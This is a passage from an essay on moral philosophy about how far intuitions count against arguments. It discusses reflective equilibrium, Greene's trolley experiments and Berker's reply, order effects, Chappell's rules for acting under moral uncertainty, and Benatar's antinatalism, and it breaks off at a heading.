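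These patterns come from a handful of cases whose outcomes we already know, so they might not hold for the next argument. Singer's conclusion about famine relief does fairly well on both counts, since most of the cost falls on people who choose to give, and they can stop if the aid does no good. Yet after more than fifty years, few people have accepted it. That may be because it is false, or because accepting it would require more of the people judging it than Condorcet and Bentham asked of most of their readers.

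## Intuition as evidence against an argument

Many people who reject Singer's conclusion about famine relief cannot say which of his premises is false. They are more confident that the conclusion is wrong than that all the premises are true. Whether this confidence justifies rejecting a premise depends partly on how reliable such intuitions are.

### Moore's pencil

In lectures he gave in 1910 and 1911, G. E. Moore discussed two principles of Hume's that together imply that nobody knows whether material objects exist. He answered with a pencil:

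1. If Hume's principles are true, I do not know that this pencil exists.
2. I do know that this pencil exists.
3. So at least one of Hume's principles is false.

A sceptic will object that the second premise is the point in dispute. Moore replied that sceptics must also rely on premises, and that he was more certain the pencil existed than that their premises were true.

We can answer Rothbard in the same way. His conclusion that the law may not make parents feed their children depends on two premises, one about when the law may use force and one about whether neglect counts as an invasion. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of each premise and fairly sure that the conclusion is false, and that these opinions are independent. On noticing that the argument is valid, the reader should rule out the combination in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false, and scale up the probabilities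 of the other combinations in proportion.

| Confidence that the conclusion is false, before | After | Confidence in each premise, after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43% | 72% |
| 90% | 63% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% | 50% |

A reader who was 80% sure that the law may make parents feed their children should now think it more likely that Rothbard is right. A reader who was 99% sure should hardly change their mind about the baby, but should become much less confident in the premises. Finding out which premise is at fault takes an argument separate from this calculation, such as the argument that parents have created someone who cannot survive without help.

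This calculation takes the reader's confidence as given. John C. Calhoun might have been 99% sure that slaves had no right to be free, and the same calculation would have favored keeping his opinion. Moore could at least pick up his pencil and ask other people whether they saw it too, but moral convictions need some other check.

### Revising a principle and revising a judgement

One way to check a conviction is to see how it fits with everything else a person believes. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described this method in a 1955 discussion of logic. He thought we should change a rule of inference if it permits an inference we cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its goal *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which someone's principles and judgements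 about cases fit together. He wanted people to start from their *considered judgements*, the ones they make when they are not upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer.

Sometimes the principle has to change. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the view that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. He imagines a man who borrows weapons from a friend, who then goes mad and asks for them back. Everyone agrees the man should not return them. We might therefore revise the principle to "return what you have borrowed unless the owner would come to harm by it". But this would allow me to keep the £50 I owe a friend because I think he will spend it on drink. That seems wrong, so we might limit the exception to owners who have lost their reason or who would endanger someone else.

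In other cases the judgement has to change. The economist Thomas Schelling used to question his students about tax reductions for families with children. Here is a version with invented figures:

| | Tax without a child | Tax with one child |
|---|---|---|
| Poor couple | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| Rich couple | £40,000 | £39,000 |

Most people think a rich couple should not get a bigger tax reduction for having a child than a poor couple, so £1,000 for each seems fair. Now suppose we treat couples with a child as the normal case and describe childless couples as paying a surcharge. Most people think a poor childless couple should not pay as large a surcharge as a rich one, so £1,000 for each seems unfair. But the tax bills are the same under both descriptions. Hardly anyone would reject the principle that the fairness of a tax bill does not depend on what we call it, so we must give up one of the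 two judgements. If we also think the reduction exists to help with the cost of a child, which a poor couple finds harder to meet, we will keep the judgement about the reduction and drop the one about the surcharge.

The usual objection is that this method only makes people's prejudices consistent. Calhoun, for example, made his beliefs fit together quite well by rejecting the principle of equality. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, argues that we should not test moral theories this way, because many common intuitions come from mental shortcuts.

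Defenders reply that the equilibrium should be *wide*, meaning that a person must also consider the best arguments for rival theories and whatever scientists have learned about where moral beliefs come from. According to *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009), Folke Tersman answered Singer in this way. If experiments show that some intuitions are unreliable, a person using the method should take that into account too.

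This is a good answer to the charge that the method ignores evidence, but the method doesn't guarantee that everyone who follows it will reach true beliefs, or even the same ones. Singer's alternative doesn't guarantee this either, since he also has to start from something he finds obvious, such as that suffering is bad. The method leaves open how much weight an intuition deserves when it conflicts with a principle. Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have tried to show that some intuitions deserve no weight at all.

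### Greene's experiment

The argument starts from two cases that philosophers have discussed since the 1970s. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can save them by hitting a switch that turns it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, you are on a footbridge next to a large stranger, and you can save the five only by pushing him onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Most people think you should hit the switch but should not push the stranger.

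It is hard to find a principle that explains the difference. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track is only in the way. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if it did not hit the one person. Turning the trolley would then use that person's body to stop it, and most people still approve of turning it.

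In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and four colleagues proposed that the difference is emotional, because the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets people more than the thought of hitting a switch. To test this, they wrote 60 dilemmas. Some were *personal*, meaning roughly that the action would seriously injure a particular person, and not merely by diverting an existing threat. Others were moral but impersonal, such as whether to keep the money from a lost wallet. The rest were not moral, such as whether to take a bus or a train. In each of two experiments, nine people judged the proposed actions "appropriate" or "inappropriate" while in a brain scanner.

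Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in several brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. The result for one of the memory areas, the middle frontal gyrus, did not appear in the second experiment. Greene also predicted that people who approved of pushing would take longer to answer, because they had to overcome an emotional reaction. For personal dilemmas, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate".

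That last result was a statistical mistake. The personal dilemmas included cases like an architect who considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Almost everyone says no to this at once, which lowers the average time for "inappropriate". Suppose, for example, that 100 people answer two questions. The easy one takes everybody 4 seconds, and 95 say no. The hard one takes everybody 7 seconds, and 50 say no. The average time is 6.7 seconds for a yes and 5.0 for a no, although yes and no answers took equally long on each question. When Greene and his colleagues later left out the easy cases, they found no reliable difference.

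The classification of dilemmas had problems too. Five moral philosophers reviewed 19 of the personal dilemmas, and most of the philosophers thought that only five involved a choice between a utilitarian option and a *deontological* one, which is based on duties or rights that do not depend on the best outcome. In a case by Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading towards five people on a giant turntable. You can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will crush a bystander. This is personal by Greene's definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has since conceded that the definition does not work. Berker accepts that the scans still suggest something like the emotional theory may be true. However, a later study by Greene's group linked one emotional area of the brain to approval of pushing.

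### From the scanner to a moral conclusion

The 2001 paper says plainly that its conclusion is "descriptive rather than prescriptive". An explanation of why people condemn pushing does not show whether they are right. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, went further, and so did Greene in later work. For most of human history people could only hurt each other at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so it is not surprising that such violence provokes a strong reaction and that hitting a switch does not. Berker reconstructs their best argument roughly as follows:

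1. The emotional reaction behind deontological intuitions responds to how close and personal a harm is.
2. How close and personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So the reaction responds to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike utilitarian ones, carry no weight.

Many people would accept the second premise. In a newspaper column reprinted as *Should we trust our moral intuitions* (2007), Singer wrote that blowing people up with bombs is no better than clubbing them to death. But the premise is itself a moral intuition, and no brain scan could confirm it.

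Berker attacks the argument at several points. Kamm's turntable case makes the first premise doubtful, since people seem to accept a harm in it that is very close and personal. Whatever the reaction really responds to might also turn out to be morally important. For example, it does not seem irrelevant whether you start a new threat or divert an existing one. The last step also requires a comparison with utilitarian intuitions, which a critic could say are just as bad because they ignore that the person who dies gets nothing in return for the benefit to the other five.

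Berker's main objection is that the brain data add nothing to the argument. If we delete the word "emotional", the argument is exactly as strong as before, because it depends only on which features people respond to and whether those features matter. He also imagines finding that the brain area that is active when people make a certain mistake in logic is also active when they judge that killing babies is wrong. This finding alone would not make us give up the judgement. We would want to know whether it rests on the same mistake, and we could find that out only by examining the reasoning. On Berker's view, brain scans can help us decide where to look, but they cannot justify a moral conclusion.

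This seems right about the scans, but other experiments can contribute. Whether people object to using muscular force or to using someone as a means is a question of fact, and philosophers have often been wrong about what drives their own judgements. An experiment can establish the first premise, but the argument also needs a moral premise that nobody seriously disputes. Singer and Greene's premise about closeness nearly meets that standard. The premise that the order of two questions makes no moral difference would be even safer.

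Greene began a reply in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), and in 2014 he published another argument, that quick, automatic judgements are unreliable about problems with which people have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. He thought the footbridge case was probably one of them. The lecture slides *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* object that calling a case bizarre proves little, since chess could be described as moving oddly shaped bits of wood about according to arcane rules, and experienced players still have good hunches about it.

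The slides suggest a better test, from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. We should trust an intuition if our past experience resembles the present case and we have had plenty of accurate feedback. Chess players get that feedback when they lose, but people who learn that a decision hurt someone still aren't told whether it was morally right. The slides conclude that our intuitions about at least some of the cases philosophers invent must fail the test, and draw the same conclusion about "debatable principles". If that is right, Greene's later argument also threatens the general claims that utilitarians rely on.

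### Evolution and the good of strangers

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer think that one general claim escapes. In an article of 2012 and a book of 2014, they used evolution to resolve the conflict that had defeated Sidgwick, between a person's own good and the good of everyone. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Natural selection would lead people to put themselves and their children first, whether or not they ought to.
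2. So the fact that self-interest seems obviously reasonable is weak evidence that it is.
3. Natural selection would not lead people to think that a stranger's good matters as much as their own.
4. So the best explanation of why careful thinkers in several traditions have believed this is that they reached it by reasoning.
5. So we should keep the principle of universal benevolence and give up egoism.

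Singer's earlier article supports the biological premises. Genes that make animals favour their relatives tend to spread because relatives share them. Monkeys pick parasites off other monkeys and may attack those that don't return the favour, which could be the origin of our ideas of fairness. But Singer sees no evolutionary advantage in caring about others merely because they are human.

The argument is not convincing, because evolution and reasoning are not the only possible explanations for impartial ideas. Traders who deal fairly with strangers do better business, and religions that welcome everyone gain converts, so impartial ideas could spread without being true. Berker thinks utilitarian intuitions are presumably just as much a product of evolution, directly or indirectly.

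Guy Kahane has raised a different difficulty. Universal benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good but does not specify what that good is. Utilitarians say it is pleasure and the absence of pain, and evolution can easily explain why people believe this, since animals that did not mind pain would have been less likely to survive. If an evolutionary explanation discredits egoism, it should discredit this belief too, and universal benevolence would then give us nothing to promote. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that we know from experience how bad pain is. An egoist could reply that her experience shows her only how bad her own pain is.

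Berker points out that mathematicians also evolved, which is no reason to doubt arithmetic. An evolutionary explanation weakens a belief only if people would have come to hold it whether or not it was true. People who miscounted lions were less likely to survive, so there is a reason to expect our ancestors to have counted correctly. It is much harder to say whether there is a comparable reason in ethics. The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street think there is none. Joyce concludes that all our moral judgements are unjustified, while Street concludes that they would be unjustified if moral facts existed independently of what we value. Neither conclusion supports benevolence over self-interest.

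### Order, wording and country

The order in which someone hears two cases does not affect whether either act is right. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported an experiment in which they presented pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. People who considered pushing a man to his death before they considered the switch case were more likely to judge the two cases alike than people who considered the switch case first. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the others.

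After judging the cases, the philosophers said whether they accepted a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. Their answers also depended on which cases they had seen first. So we cannot avoid unreliable case judgements just by starting from principles, because people may adjust their principles to fit what they have just said about a case.

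In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording of problems, such as one about a disease that threatens 600 people. "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same result, but people are more willing to gamble when they read the second. Philosophers showed this effect too. It made no difference whether the experimenters asked them to pause and consider other ways of describing the case, or whether the philosophers said they were experts on the issue and had held a stable opinion beforehand.

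Most moral judgements may be stable despite these results. Suppose 60% of people approve of an act when they hear about it first and 40% when they hear about it second. The order may have changed the answers of only 20%, while the other 80% would answer the same way in either case. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that moral intuitions are more reliable than critics inferred from such studies. But stable answers can be wrong. In this example, 40% would always approve and 40% would always disapprove, so if the question has a right answer, half of the people with stable opinions must be mistaken.

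Perhaps learning about such disagreement should make people less sure of themselves. Harman imagines Anne, who thinks it wrong to push the man off the footbridge and then learns that many thoughtful people disagree. Harman thinks that if Anne had good grounds before, she still has them and can conclude that the others are mistaken. That is harder to accept if Anne also learns that she might have answered differently had someone asked her about the switch first. Harman adds that surveys would probably find just as much disagreement about general principles, so disagreement is no reason to trust principles over judgments about cases.

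In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues reported a study of the footbridge reaction in 45 countries. They gave about 27,500 people versions of the trolley cases that Greene and others had used in 2009. In every group of countries, people judged the sacrifice more harshly when the agent used physical force on the victim. In Western countries, force mattered more when the agent also meant to use the victim to stop the trolley, but the evidence for this in other countries was inconclusive.

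So the reaction to physical force is not just a local custom. It could be a moral insight that people everywhere share or an inherited reflex, and it could also partly reflect a reasonable doubt that pushing would work. In the 2009 study, as Berker notes, people who would not assume that pushing was certain to save the five were more likely to condemn it. They may have been judging a different case, in which someone kills a stranger on the chance that it will help.

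Language models may not be a reliable check on human moral judgements. A 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that the models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so reversing the wording of a question could change their advice.

### Fitting a curve to noisy judgements

The economist Robin Hanson compares moral theory to a curve drawn through noisy measurements, where the measurements are our judgements about particular cases. If the measurements are very accurate, the curve should pass close to all of them, even if it has to bend a lot. If they contain large errors, a curve that passes through every point will follow the errors, and a simpler curve will be more accurate.

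Suppose the true values of some quantity are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an unreliable instrument gives 1.4, 1.7, 3.3, 3.6 and 5.2. A fourth-degree curve can pass through all five readings, but it predicts that the next value will be 15.9. The best straight line misses every reading by a little and predicts 5.9, which is close to the true value of 6.

On this view, the intuition about the footbridge is one unreliable piece of evidence among thousands. A theory that conflicts with a few strong intuitions may therefore still be the best available, and adding exceptions to a principle until it matches our intuition in every case probably makes it worse. Hanson therefore favours simple moral principles, and thinks these principles should be simpler the less we trust our intuitions.

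A straight line works well here because the errors are random and the truth happens to be a straight line. If the instrument always read 2 too high, the line would also be 2 too high, and smoothing would not correct it. People who favour their own families or countries make systematic errors like this. Morality may also be complicated, as Ross thought, in which case enough good readings would give us reason to draw a curve with several bends. The comparison answers people who reject a well-supported theory because of a single odd case. But it gives no reason to extend the simple curve far beyond the range of the readings, where most extreme conclusions are.

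### Trusting some intuitions more than others

Michael Huemer thinks we have some reason to believe our intuitions unless we have grounds to doubt them. In his 2008 article *Revisionary Intuitionism*, he looked for the intuitions we have least reason to doubt. He argued that emotion, culture and evolution are most likely to distort judgements about particular cases and everyday rules. Sweeping theories, such as that the right act is always the one with the best results, tend to generalise from too few examples. He put most trust in *formal* intuitions, such as that "better than" is transitive. Nobody has much to gain by believing this, and it is hard to see why any culture would teach it if it were false.

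The order effects support part of Huemer's view, since they affected case judgements and a principle of the middle kind. But formal intuitions can mislead too. It may seem obvious that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong, but this would fail for two poisonous drugs that cancel each other out. Giving a patient either drug alone would be wrong, but giving both would be harmless. Temkin and Rachels reject even the principle about "better than". Formal principles also give very little guidance about what to do unless we add more substantive claims, as Huemer did when he defended the Repugnant Conclusion.

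Herok (2023), in *Biting the bullet*, rejects an assumption that Hanson and Huemer share, at least as a description of how moral philosophers work. Many philosophers say they use intuitions as evidence, which Herok argues is a myth. If they did, he asks, why would their conclusions be so counterintuitive? One of his examples is David Benatar, who argues that being born is always a harm.

Herok grants that philosophers make claims that happen to be intuitive, but denies that they support a claim by pointing out that it seems true. When Judith Thomson's friends disagreed with her about versions of the trolley case, she looked for a reason, such as how serious a right the act would violate, rather than counting votes or asking whose feeling was stronger. Years later she concluded that nobody could explain why a bystander may turn the trolley, and so decided that it was not permissible after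 all. Similarly, a detective may follow a hunch about a suspect but will not offer it as evidence in court.

Harman makes a similar distinction. The premise of an argument about the footbridge is that pushing the man is wrong, not that most people think so, so surveys do not directly refute the argument. Herok goes further and concludes that experimental philosophy, which studies people's intuitions, is largely pointless. By contrast, Andow (2021) says that some of what philosophers do is puzzling if they do not use intuitions as evidence.

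Herok may be right about what philosophers write, but the experiments are still useful. Every argument eventually rests on a premise that the author expects readers to accept without further support. If readers would have rejected that premise had they read two paragraphs in the opposite order, they ought to know that, even if the author never mentioned intuition.

### The most doubtful intuitions

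The experiments cast most doubt on judgements that compare unusual cases differing mainly in how someone causes a harm, such as by hand or with a switch. These judgements change with the order of the questions, depend on physical force in a way that is hard to justify, and concern situations hardly anyone has experienced. Rules that philosophers built to fit them, such as the doctrine of double effect, are almost as doubtful. Intuitions about the footbridge case are therefore weak evidence against utilitarianism.

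The same experiments give little reason to doubt that parents must feed their babies. People have long experience of babies, and nobody has shown that this judgement changes with the order of the questions. Evolution can explain why we care about babies, but the judgement also fits with many of our other beliefs, including that a baby's suffering is bad and that people should look after those they have made dependent on them. The judgement is good evidence against Rothbard's premise about force.

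Huge numbers are another reason to doubt an intuition, as Huemer argued in defending the Repugnant Conclusion. They cast doubt on intuitions against the conclusion, and also on intuitions in favour of any step towards it that depends on such numbers.

The conviction that we have no duty to give to famine relief has several of the faults that critics find in other intuitions. We stand to gain from it, so it would not count as one of Rawls's considered judgements. Evolution would have led us to care less about distant strangers, whether or not they matter less. Wei Dai's worry about the order of arguments also applies, since a person may feel differently about the refugees after thinking about the drowning child than after paying the rent. On its own, this conviction is weak evidence against Singer's premises. But giving it up does not commit us to his conclusion, because the rescue principle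 is also an intuition, and Singer supports it largely with a single case about a pond.

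## Acting on a conclusion one cannot refute

Someone who can find no fault in Singer's rescue principle, and who no longer trusts the feeling that it is too demanding, still has to decide how much of next month's salary to give away. A person can believe a conclusion without acting on it, and some philosophers have deliberately kept the two separate.

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes planned to reject every belief he could doubt. He adopted a provisional morality to live by in the meantime, just as someone who pulls down his house needs somewhere to stay until he has built another. He would obey the laws and customs of his country, and where opinions differed he would follow the most moderate ones that sensible people held. Once he had chosen a course, he would keep to it even if his reasons were doubtful, because travellers lost in a forest do better to walk in a straight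 line than to wander. He would also try to change his desires rather than the world.

Descartes chose moderate opinions because, if he was wrong, he would be less far from the right path than if he had chosen one extreme and the truth lay at the other. He did not claim that moderate opinions were true. His reasoning works only if the truth is about as likely to lie on one side of current opinion as on the other. Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic, whose West India Company captured the African fort of Elmina in the year the *Discourse* appeared and later shipped slaves from it. A moderate opinion there might have been that the traders should treat their captives less cruelly. He meant to examine his borrowed opinions later, but he died in 1650 without publishing a complete ethics to replace them.

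### What students bought for lunch

Most people who fail to act on an argument have no such policy. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) measured how much an ordinary philosophy class changes what people do. Singer, who made the famine argument, and Cokelet expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but report eating it about as often.

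The experiment involved 1,332 students in four introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other groups read an article by Singer about giving to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each group discussed its article for fifty minutes and could watch a related video. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food receipts from the 495 students who had paid with their student cards.

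They ran a second study in 2019, described in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). This time everyone in three courses read the article on meat, and about half of the groups also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The comparison group were students not taking the courses. The table shows what percentage of purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, contained meat.

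| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, discussed meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

The fall in the group without the film, from 30% to 25% counting purchases of every price, only just passed the usual statistical test and could easily be chance. The second study had receipts from only 113 of the students who took the classes, too few to settle how much the film mattered. It did answer one doubt about the first study, where vegetarians taught all the meat classes. Most of the teachers in 2019 ate meat, and their students cut back about as much as the others.

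Students' opinions changed more than their purchases. In 2019 the share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not they saw the film. But the students who agreed still bought meat in 20% of their later purchases, compared with 26% for those who did not. In the first study Schwitzgebel and colleagues found only one student who seemed to have become a vegetarian. They also sent out $10 restaurant vouchers and found no effect on what students bought with them. Students used only a third of the vouchers, and in each group one in ten of those who used one chose something without meat. The effect on card purchases lasted at least several weeks, but the pandemic prevented the researchers from checking whether it lasted a year.

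Students who had read Singer's own article were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who had read about meat, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the students may have resented the challenge, or may have seen more clearly how much they would have to give up. This was one answer on a questionnaire, and nobody measured what the students gave. The result does fit a difference between the two arguments, since a student can act on the argument about meat by ordering a meal without it, while Singer's principle applies again after every gift.

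An argument can move people partway towards its conclusion, but few go all the way. Stopping short protects them from bad arguments but also lets them ignore good ones.

### A moral to-do list

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks people should use this gap deliberately. In *The train to crazy town*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June, Chappell (2026) argues that people think more honestly when they do not feel bound to act on their conclusions. His students reason worst about charity and meat, because they feel they must defend what they already do. He would rather they say they ought to do more and that it is on their moral to-do list.

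This is good advice for a seminar, but a person can leave a conclusion on the list for life without acting on it. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery for decades but freed only a handful of the more than 600 people he owned. His beliefs about slavery were better than those of most planters, but they made very little difference to the people he kept enslaved.

Chappell wants people to act on abstract arguments, within limits, and proposes a separate safeguard against each of two dangers. The first is swamping, where following an argument could take all of a person's money and effort. The second is extremism, where someone does something terrible because a calculation favours it.

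### Dividing $10,000 among three outlooks

Suppose a donor with $10,000 is unsure which of three moral outlooks is right. The first favours helping poor people now, the second helping farmed animals, and the third protecting the distant future. She could *maximise expected value* across theories by multiplying her credence in each outlook by the good a dollar would do if that outlook were right, and giving to the cause with the highest result. Chappell prefers to divide resources among the outlooks in proportion to their credibility, as if each had its own agent with its own budget.

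| Outlook | Credence | Good per dollar if right | Credence × good | If she maximises | If she divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people now | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Farmed animals | 30% | 10 | 3 | $0 | $3,000 |
| The distant future | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

If she maximises, she gives everything to the outlook she finds least credible. She would still do so if her credence in it fell to 1%, and would switch to the second outlook only below 0.3%. If she divides instead, she gives the least credible outlook a tenth.

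A maximiser will reply that dividing the money wastes it. By the donor's own figures, the expected value is 1,000,000 units if she gives everything to the third outlook and 112,600 if she divides, so dividing gives up almost nine-tenths of the good she could expect to do. A maximiser might also divide her money if each extra dollar did less good than the one before, but here the value of a dollar to the third outlook would have to fall by 97% before she gave anything to the second.

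Chappell answers that the figures do not deserve so much trust. Someone who has misjudged the third outlook's stakes by a factor of a thousand will lose her whole budget by maximising, but only a tenth of it by dividing. The figures also assume a common scale. To fill in the third column for Bentham's theory and Ross's, one would have to say how many broken promises are as bad as a death. There is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between theories, and dividing the budget in proportion to credence avoids the need to do so.

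### Whether the division is arbitrary

The rule is less arbitrary than it may seem, because the result does not depend on how the donor counts outlooks. If she splits the third into two versions with credences of 5% each, each version gets $500 and the total is the same.

Swamping can still occur within an outlook. Suppose the third agent maximises expected value with her $1,000 and hears about the positronium laboratory in Dyson's Wager. She will send the laboratory all of it, however small the chance of success. If the donor instead treats the hope of infinite value as a fourth outlook, with a credence near zero, the laboratory gets nothing. Chappell would say that an outlook must be credible before it gets any budget, which he admits is a matter of judgement. He also concedes that allocating by credence alone is somewhat arbitrary, but says he does not know how to account for the stakes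 without bringing swamping back.

Some decisions also cannot be divided the way money can. A couple deciding whether to have a child cannot give 60% of the decision to one theory. They could draw lots, with each theory's chance of winning equal to their credence in it, but few people would want to decide that way.

A harder case is a planter in 1780 who owns a hundred slaves and thinks there is a 5% chance that the abolitionists are right. If he divides his slaves as the donor divides her money, he will free five of them. If he maximises, he may well free them all, because the possible wrong of keeping them enslaved is so much greater than his loss of income. Considering the stakes gives the better answer here. Chappell can say that his rule is for sharing resources among good causes and does not permit anyone to continue a possible crime on a slightly smaller scale. That restriction is reasonable,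 but we must then know which choices might wrong someone before we apply the rule.

The rule's implications also depend on whose resources we divide. The rule is meant to restrain single-mindedness, but applying it to society's resources can lead a donor to support only one cause. Chappell thinks society as a whole should spread its efforts. If society spends almost nothing on a cause that deserves a tenth of its budget, a donor who wants to correct this should give the cause all $10,000. Chappell accepts this, and does not want to discourage people who devote themselves to one neglected cause.

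### When a calculation favours breaking a rule

To guard against extremism, Chappell argues that people should distrust any calculation that favours breaking an ordinary moral rule, such as those against stealing and killing. He calls relying on such calculations *naive instrumentalism*. He thinks such calculations come from wishful thinking or error far more often than from a real exception to the rule, and that the person calculating cannot tell which.

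Suppose breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it in 20 situations out of 1,000. A careful person recognises 18 of these but also wrongly sees an exception in a tenth of the other 980, or 98 situations. When she calculates that breaking the rule would do more good, she is therefore wrong 84% of the time. If each mistake does as much harm as each success does good, she should keep the rule despite her calculation.

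The result reverses if each success does more than about five and a half times as much good as each mistake does harm, and someone who thinks the survival of humanity depends on her will believe that her successes would do that much good. Chappell answers that we should expect violence and theft to damage the cause they are meant to serve, and should not expect to identify the exceptions reliably in advance. He objects to people who treat a warning that AI might destroy humanity as incitement to attack the heads of AI companies. He points out that elections also have high stakes, and that we can say so without supporting assassination.

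He is therefore open to speculative arguments that widen our concern or protect against more kinds of disaster, such as arguments for helping shrimp or future people. He thinks we can discuss arguments that would expose people to disaster, such as those for theft for charity or the double-or-nothing gamble with the world, but should not act on them.

Many philosophers would say that a utilitarian needs this safeguard only because utilitarianism has no real rules. A deontologist already believes that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do more good. Chappell replies that most deontologists are moderate and allow people to break a rule when enough is at stake. A moderate might forbid killing one person to save five but permit it to save a million. So someone who believes a million lives depend on a murder will reach the same conclusion whether they are a utilitarian or a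 moderate deontologist. Only an absolutist such as Gewirth, who thought Abrams must let the city be destroyed, avoids that conclusion.

The reply is right about the largest stakes. At lower stakes, deontology still makes a difference, since a moderate deontologist would not permit a fanatic to commit a murder that he imagines would save five people. The moderate can also explain what is wrong with the murder by pointing to the victim. On Chappell's account, we should tell a would-be assassin that his plan will backfire, but that gives him no reason to stop if he has good evidence that it will work.

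### John Brown and Frederick Douglass

A rule against breaking rules might also have stopped people who were right to resist. Chappell's test is whether common sense would recognise the situation as a legitimate exception, as it does with lying to the murderer at the door. He says that common sense may contain information that a calculation leaves out, and that it also determines how other people will react.

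The test permits some resistance. A Dutch family who lied to the police about the Jews in their attic was in almost exactly the situation Kant described, and most people would say they were right. But common sense varies from place to place, so the test works worst where the local morality is most mistaken. In the 1850s many people in Boston thought it admirable to hide a fugitive slave, while most white people in Charleston thought it theft. A Charleston woman who doubted her neighbours but applied the test would have consulted their common sense and turned the fugitive away.

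In October 1859 the abolitionist John Brown and about twenty men seized the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to start a slave revolt. The first person they killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free black railway worker. Marines captured Brown within two days, and Virginia hanged him in December. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, agreed with Brown that slavery was a crime and that slaves could justly fight it, but he had refused to join the raid because he thought Brown was walking into a trap.

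Douglass had the kind of doubt that Chappell recommends, and he was right about Harpers Ferry. But the raid also frightened the South and may have hastened the war that ended slavery. If we still cannot say whether it did more good than harm, Brown could hardly have known in advance. That uncertainty is a reason for restraint, but it also makes it hard to be sure that violence always backfires. A firmer distinction is that the people who hid fugitives risked prison themselves, whereas Brown's plan endangered bystanders like Shepherd.

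### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar defends a conclusion at least as extreme as any in this debate. Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, and that it would be better if humanity died out because people stopped having them. This view is called *antinatalism*. His best-known argument compares a person's existing with the same person's never existing:

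| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody misses it |

As far as pain is concerned, never existing is better. As far as pleasure is concerned, Benatar thinks existing is no better, because the person who never exists is not missing anything. So never existing has an advantage and no disadvantage, and any life with some pain in it is a harm to the person who has it. (To show that the harm is serious, he argues separately that most lives are much worse than the people living them suppose.)

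The asymmetry would explain some common judgements. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but do not think a couple has a duty to create a happy one. We feel sorry for people who suffer in a distant country, but do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Critics can explain these judgements in other ways. Perhaps our duties to avoid causing harm are stronger than our duties to provide benefits, which would explain the judgement about the couple without any claim about the value of absent pleasure. It is also odd to hold that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to benefit from it, but that the absence of pleasure is not bad because nobody exists to miss it. If both absences count, or neither does, then a happy enough life is a benefit.

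Benatar answers with an analogy about two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill but would recover slowly. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. But quick recovery is valuable only because it shortens an illness, whereas listening to music can be good for someone who was not suffering.

The argument also implies that a century of bliss with one pinprick is a slight harm. Benatar regards intuitions against his conclusions as unreliable, but his asymmetry gets much of its support from intuitions about couples and islands. The asymmetry also conflicts with the Benign Addition Principle, which most people find at least as plausible.

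### The Palm Springs bombing

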